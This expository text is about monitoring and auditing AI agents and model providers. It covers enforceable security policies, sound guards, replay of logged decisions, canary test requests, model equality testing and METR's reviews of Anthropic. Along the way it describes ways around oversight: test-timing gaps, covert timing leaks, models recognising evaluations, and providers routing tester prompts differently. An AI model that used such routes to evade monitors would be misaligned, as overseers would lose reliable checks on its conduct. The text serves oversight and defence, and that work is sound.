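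In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only follow a program's steps and stop the program before a violation. Reference monitors, firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do next or what it would have done with different inputs. A rule therefore has to meet three requirements:

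1. It judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it.
3. Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to remember only one fact:

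```
no file read yet:    read → remember it       send → allow
a file was read:     read → allow             send → stop the program
```

The email rule is also a safety property, because one message to an outside address breaks it and nothing can undo that. A rule that the agent must eventually answer every customer is not a safety property. However long a customer has waited, the agent might still answer tomorrow, so a monitor could never detect a violation. A 24-hour deadline would make the rule a safety property, but a monitor could only report a missed deadline, because stopping the agent does not send the answer.

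Rules about what somebody can infer fail the first requirement. An agent could reveal whether a secret merger is going ahead by sending the lunch menu at noon if it is and at one o'clock if it is not. Each message is harmless by itself, and the leak is visible only when the two runs are compared. A rule that the agent must treat customers alike whatever their nationality also needs such a comparison, so an auditor has to test it with pairs of requests.

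A monitor can still prevent a leak by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property. Tether does this by refusing uploads to unapproved websites once the agent has read anything confidential. Schneider points out that a stricter rule never lets a violation through but may forbid harmless runs, or in the extreme case every run.

### Monitors that hold back or add actions

Later researchers studied more powerful monitors called edit automata, which can suppress an action a program attempts or insert one on its behalf. Edit automata can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

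Suppose the email company requires the agent to send the legal department a copy of every contract that it sends out. After the contract has left, the run breaks the rule, but the copy would repair it. A monitor that can only stop the agent has to choose between refusing the contract and hoping that the copy follows:

| Monitor | Agent sends the contract, then the copy | Agent sends the contract, then stops |
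|---|---|---|
| Stops the agent at the contract | Neither message leaves | Neither message leaves |
| Lets the contract through | Both leave | The contract leaves without a copy |
| Holds the contract until the agent sends the copy | Both leave | Neither message leaves |
| Sends the copy itself | Both leave, and the monitor drops the duplicate | Both leave |

The last two monitors are edit automata, and both enforce the rule without blocking an agent that follows it.

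Holding an action back works only if the agent can continue without its result. An agent can write a second email while the first one waits, but it can't summarise a web page that the monitor hasn't let it open. Inserting actions is also risky, because the monitor then acts in the agent's name and its faults can send the wrong copy to the wrong people. Real systems can also crash between two messages that the theory treats as a unit.

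### What a safeguard controls and what it can observe

The theory so far assumes that the monitor can stop every step relevant to the policy. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) drops that assumption for AI agents. In its example, an agent helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The agent's context still contains the successful check, but that check applied to the draft before her edit.

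Their framework separates events that the system controls, such as a model's answer or a tool's action, from those that users and the outside world cause. A safeguard can suppress only the events that the system controls. It can't prevent Oma's edit, but it can refuse to submit the application until the agent has checked the new draft. They prove that a guarded system obeys its policy under three conditions:

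- every event that the safeguard accepts has passed its checks
- passing the checks implies that the policy permits the event
- the record of each event agrees with what the component that produced it really returned

The safeguard also has to decide from incomplete observations. Two different situations may look the same to it, although the policy allows the action in one and forbids it in the other. Alglave and Cousot call a guard sound if it never accepts such a case:

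```
accept observation o only if the action passes the checks
in every possible situation that would produce o
```

The mail gateway shows what this costs. Suppose that contracts may not leave the company, and that projects@example.org is a mailing list which may or may not have an outside member. Priya's own mailbox never forwards messages. A sound gateway then has to decide as follows:

| What the gateway can observe | Priya's mailbox | List with staff only | List with an outsider |
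|---|---|---|---|
| The domain | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| The full address | allow | refuse | refuse |
| The address and the list's members | allow | allow | refuse |

If the gateway can observe only the domain, it has to refuse even Priya, because her address has the same domain as the list's. To be safe without refusing needlessly, the gateway must observe enough to distinguish any two situations that call for different decisions.

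Choosing which observations to collect is hard in general. Alglave and Cousot prove that deciding whether a given number of sources is enough is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. A company with a handful of possible sources can try all the combinations.

Their results depend on what the designers supply, including the list of possible situations. If nobody considered that Priya might forward her mail to a private account, the gateway will allow a leak and still count as sound.

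### Replaying logged decisions

Replay uses the log to look for violations after the event. An auditor takes the recorded requests, runs them through the policy engine with the declared policy, and compares the results with what the system did:

```
for each logged decision i:
    expected = I(B, request i, state i)
    mismatch if expected ≠ logged outcome i
```

As before, *B* is the committed file and *I* is the engine's decision. If the organisation changed its policy during the period, the auditor must use the version permitted at the time.

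Suppose the auditor replays a week of the email agent's decisions and finds 40 mismatches. If all 40 are messages to one outside domain between noon and three on Tuesday, the pattern points to the administrator's temporary rule. If they are all on one of the three servers, that server probably had an old file. Replay shows which decisions the difference affected, whereas a hash comparison would show only that something differed. Mismatches also matter when the system refused a message that the declared policy allows.

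The auditor cannot replay a message that never reached the gateway, so the log has to match an independent count of the messages sent. The auditor also needs the full requests. A receipt that contains only a request's hash lets the auditor check a copy of the request but not recover the original, so somebody has to store the messages, which creates privacy risks.

The log must also record the facts that the rule depended on when the agent acted. Suppose the agent wrote to Priya on Monday under the rule that allows mail only to current staff, and she left on Tuesday. A replay on Friday with Friday's staff list would report a violation that never happened. Worse, if the agent wrote on Monday to a former employee who was rehired by Friday, the same replay would miss a real violation.

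Finally, the engine has to give the same answer each time. Even then, replaying with the same engine repeats its mistakes. An engine that wrongly accepts notexample.org will accept it again, so the auditor will find no mismatch. A second, independently written engine could expose this fault, just as Cedar's team compares its Rust engine with a formal model.

Each policy decision affects what an AI agent does next. If the system allowed a third request that the declared policy would have refused, the log may contain a fourth request that the agent would never have made after a refusal. Replay can show that the third decision was wrong, but not what would have happened under the right one. It is therefore safer to check each decision against its recorded state than to rerun the agent from the beginning.

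### Replay when a model makes the decisions

If a language model applies the policy, some mismatches are random variation. Weng and colleagues found that up to 6.8% of small models' verdicts changed between identical runs, so a single mismatch is weak evidence that a different policy was enforced. The auditor has to measure the normal rate of disagreement and check whether the mismatches exceed it.

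Suppose there are 10,000 logged decisions, and two runs of the declared model on the same requests normally disagree on 3% of them. The auditor should expect about 300 mismatches. If the variations are independent, the standard deviation is:

```
√(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17
```

A count of 310 would be unremarkable, while 420 would be strong evidence that the system ran a different model, prompt or policy.

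This variation can easily hide a small gap. Suppose the model was switched off for 1% of the traffic, or 100 requests. If it normally blocks 2% of requests, it would have blocked only about two of those 100. Two extra mismatches are too few to notice when the count commonly varies by 17.

The auditor can do better by running each logged request 20 times under the declared setup and selecting those that the model blocks every time. If the log shows that the system allowed one of these, chance is a less likely explanation. It is still possible, because a model that blocks a request 20 times in a row might allow it up to about 14% of the time. Several such cases on one route, or within one hour, would be much harder to explain by chance. This takes 20 times as much computing as running each request once, but the auditor can reduce that by repeating only the requests that the model blocks on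 the first run.

Anthropic's search of its contractors' surviving transcripts resembled a replay, except that it used a different model from the classifiers that should have run. The search was a reasonable way to look for harm, but it could not show exactly which messages those classifiers would have blocked. To show that, an operator has to keep the old classifier, its settings and the software around it. For an exact replay, the operator can also use software that removes rounding differences.

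### Test requests

Monitoring and replay depend on what the agent happens to do. If nobody asks for anything forbidden, a filter that is off produces the same log as one that is on. Operators can tell the two apart by sending requests that the filter should always block.

For the email agent, the company could register an outside domain and have a test program request messages to addresses there. The gateway should refuse every request. Any message that arrives will reach only the company's test mailbox, and its arrival proves that it got past the gateway, whatever the log contains.

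Suppose the safeguard is off on a share *f* of traffic, and that each test takes a route at random in proportion to that traffic. One test misses the gap with probability 1 − *f*. If the tests are independent, *n* of them all miss it with probability:

```
(1 − f)^n
```

With a 1% gap and 300 tests, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, which gives the same 95% chance of detection as an auditor's sample of 300 proofs. The number needed for 95% is roughly 3 divided by *f*:

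| Share of traffic without the safeguard | Random tests for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

By the same formula, if 300 random tests are all blocked, an operator can be reasonably confident that the gap is smaller than 1%. At 50 decisions a second, a gap just under 1% could still let more than 40,000 requests a day through unchecked.

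Which routes the tests take matters far more than how many tests are run. If a safeguard is off only on a contractors' platform, no number of tests through the public API will reveal the gap. Tests through Anthropic's ordinary products would therefore not have revealed that its classifiers were missing from the human feedback platforms.

If the operator has a list of routes, testing each one directly takes fewer tests than testing at random. A route that carries 0.1% of the traffic would take about 3,000 random tests to find, but a single test aimed at it is enough if the safeguard is off for everything on that route. If only some of the route's traffic or machines lack the safeguard, the operator needs to run enough tests on it to cover the variation.

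Directed tests miss routes that nobody listed. To cover those routes, the operator could randomly sample live requests as they reach the machines running the model. It would copy each request's flags, account type and origin, but replace the text with a test. Each copy must go through the same checks as the original, and the customer must not receive its result. The sample would soon include a flag that 50,000 contractors share. This system is harder to build than a test script, and the copied requests must not have side effects, such as charging a customer or changing a file.

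The timing of tests needs the same care. The administrator's three-hour change on Tuesday covered about 1.8% of the week. Hourly tests through the affected server could not miss it, while 168 tests at random times during the week would miss it about 5% of the time. But an administrator who knows the hourly schedule could make a ten-minute change between two tests. Running one test at an unpredictable moment in each hour is a sensible compromise. At least one test will then fall within any change lasting two hours or more, and no time is certain to be free of tests.

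### Tests that the system can recognise

A test is useful only if the system treats it like any other request. A special account name, a repeated phrase or an unusual internet address could each identify it as a test. The system may also treat tests differently by accident. For example, a program may store its verdict on the first copy of a test and return that verdict for every later copy, even after the filter has failed. Varying the wording and the accounts prevents this.

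A capable AI model may recognise a test from its content. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's alignment assessment looks for signs that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and METR thought the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the results. METR also knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

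That problem is less serious for a simple mail gateway, which cannot reason about why somebody sent a message. The problem returns if the gateway uses a language model to reach its verdict.

Test requests also have to be safe to send and certain to trigger the filter. A tester should not have to write real instructions for a weapon to check that a biological filter is running. The operator can instead agree on a harmless phrase that the filter always blocks. Blocking the phrase shows that the filter is on, but not that it recognises dangerous material. To test that, the operator needs realistic examples and a measured detection rate. If the filter normally misses 5% of those examples, one miss does not show that somebody has switched it off, as it would with the agreed phrase.

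### Keeping blocking, logging and testing apart

The "internal_test" flag in the email example and Anthropic's real flag each turned off both a safeguard and its log. If the test program also carries such a flag, or if its tests skip traffic that carries one, a single mistake removes the safeguard and prevents both the log and the tests from revealing that it is gone.

Blocking, logging and testing should not depend on the same setting. If a wrong setting disables blocking on 1% of days and an independent fault disables logging on 1% of days, both are off on 0.01% of days, or about one day in 27 years. If a single setting controls both and is wrong on 1% of days, both are off more than three days a year.

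A separate program can send the tests from outside with an ordinary customer's account. The people who can grant exemptions should not be able to stop these tests or the independent count of requests. The test program and the counter should also not share dependencies with the gateway. For example, if all three read their settings from one configuration service, an error there can disable them all.

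Operators seldom need to leave traffic out of the count just because it is exempt from blocking. If privacy prevents them from storing the content, they can still record that a request came in, which route it took and whether the filter examined it.

### Testing a provider's model from outside

A customer can send requests to a provider's service without having access to its machines, and can check statistically whether the answers come from the model that the provider advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set this up as a comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the provider and to a reference copy of the model, then calculates a distance between the two sets of answers:

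```
D = average similarity among the provider's answers
  + average similarity among the reference answers
  − 2 × average similarity between the two sets
```

A simple measure of similarity counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. If both sets come from the same model, *D* should be close to zero. To judge whether *D* is too large to be due to chance, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random into two new sets, recalculate *D*, and repeat this many times. If the original *D* exceeds 95% of the shuffled values, the tester concludes that the two sources differ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

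The best test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of alteration, using an average of 10 answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues then applied this test to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. A 5% false-alarm rate would account for only one or two of these. The differences don't prove dishonesty, because a provider may have compressed the model to save memory, added a watermark or made a mistake in its software.

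Later work found ways to defeat and improve such tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) showed that methods which use only the text of answers have difficulty detecting compressed models and providers that substitute a cheaper model on some requests. Compared with substituting on every request, substituting on a share *f* of them multiplies the distance *D* by *f*². A substitution on one request in ten therefore makes *D* a hundred times smaller, and the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many answers. Test requests with a definite right outcome are much more efficient, because the number needed grows only in proportion to 1/*f*.

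A more sensitive method uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that asking for a single word fragment and averaging these probabilities over repeated requests can reveal a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But many providers do not disclose the probabilities. A provider that recognises the tester's prompts can also send them to the genuine model and send everyone else's to a cheaper one.

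These tests can detect a changed system prompt if it alters the answers to the tester's prompts. An instruction that applies only to questions about elections would probably not affect answers about cooking. The tester also needs a reference copy of the model with the same weights and the declared system prompt, which she can build if the weights are public but not if they are secret. If they are secret, she can compare this week's answers with last week's. That may reveal a change, but not whether the provider changed the prompt, the weights or the software, or whether either version followed the declared policy.

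A missing filter is harder to detect this way. A filter that blocks requests for biological weapons leaves ordinary answers unchanged, so the two sets of answers would match whether it was on or off. To find out, the tester has to send requests the filter should block, and the provider may suspend her account for this. Even a well-designed test covers only the routes an outside customer can use. It also can't check safeguards with no visible effect, such as a monitor that allows an answer but reports the conversation to staff.

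### Private access for auditors

Outside evaluators can examine such hidden safeguards if a company lets them see its internal evidence. METR has done this several times for Anthropic. Its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

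They also concluded, from examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader could have followed every step of the public version's argument and still overrated the monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not inspect the monitoring systems. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes in wording and methodology that did not affect the conclusions. Readers cannot examine the examples behind the review's verdict on the monitoring.

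Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to study the unpublished material and publish their evidence and reasoning about the risks. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

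Greater access came with heavier redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important pieces of evidence it could and could not discuss. But it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

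METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that depended on Anthropic's goodwill might have been slower to publish that disagreement.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack but writes in a personal capacity. In her view, companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify cleanly, so evaluators should focus on producing new evidence. Publishing it would let competitors copy methods that work and let outside scientists help set standards. It would also let people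 judge the evaluators. Otherwise, a company could choose a friendly one without anyone being able to tell. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited time prevent full openness, and notes that METR's report on the attack described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

Private access and public proof suit different questions. A cryptographic proof or an attested receipt lets an outsider check a claim without trusting an evaluator, but only if somebody has already stated the claim exactly. Anthropic had left its human feedback platforms out of its risk assessment, for example, so nobody would have thought to publish a proof about them. An evaluator who can question staff, read internal reports and compare traffic counts has a chance of finding such an omission. But she sees the company only during one period, and her access depends on its continued consent.

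An evaluator can make private findings easier to check later. She can publish how many test requests she sent, which kinds of route they covered and how many got through, even if the requests must stay secret. She can also publish a hash of the redacted evidence, so that a court or regulator that later obtains the evidence can confirm it is what she relied on.
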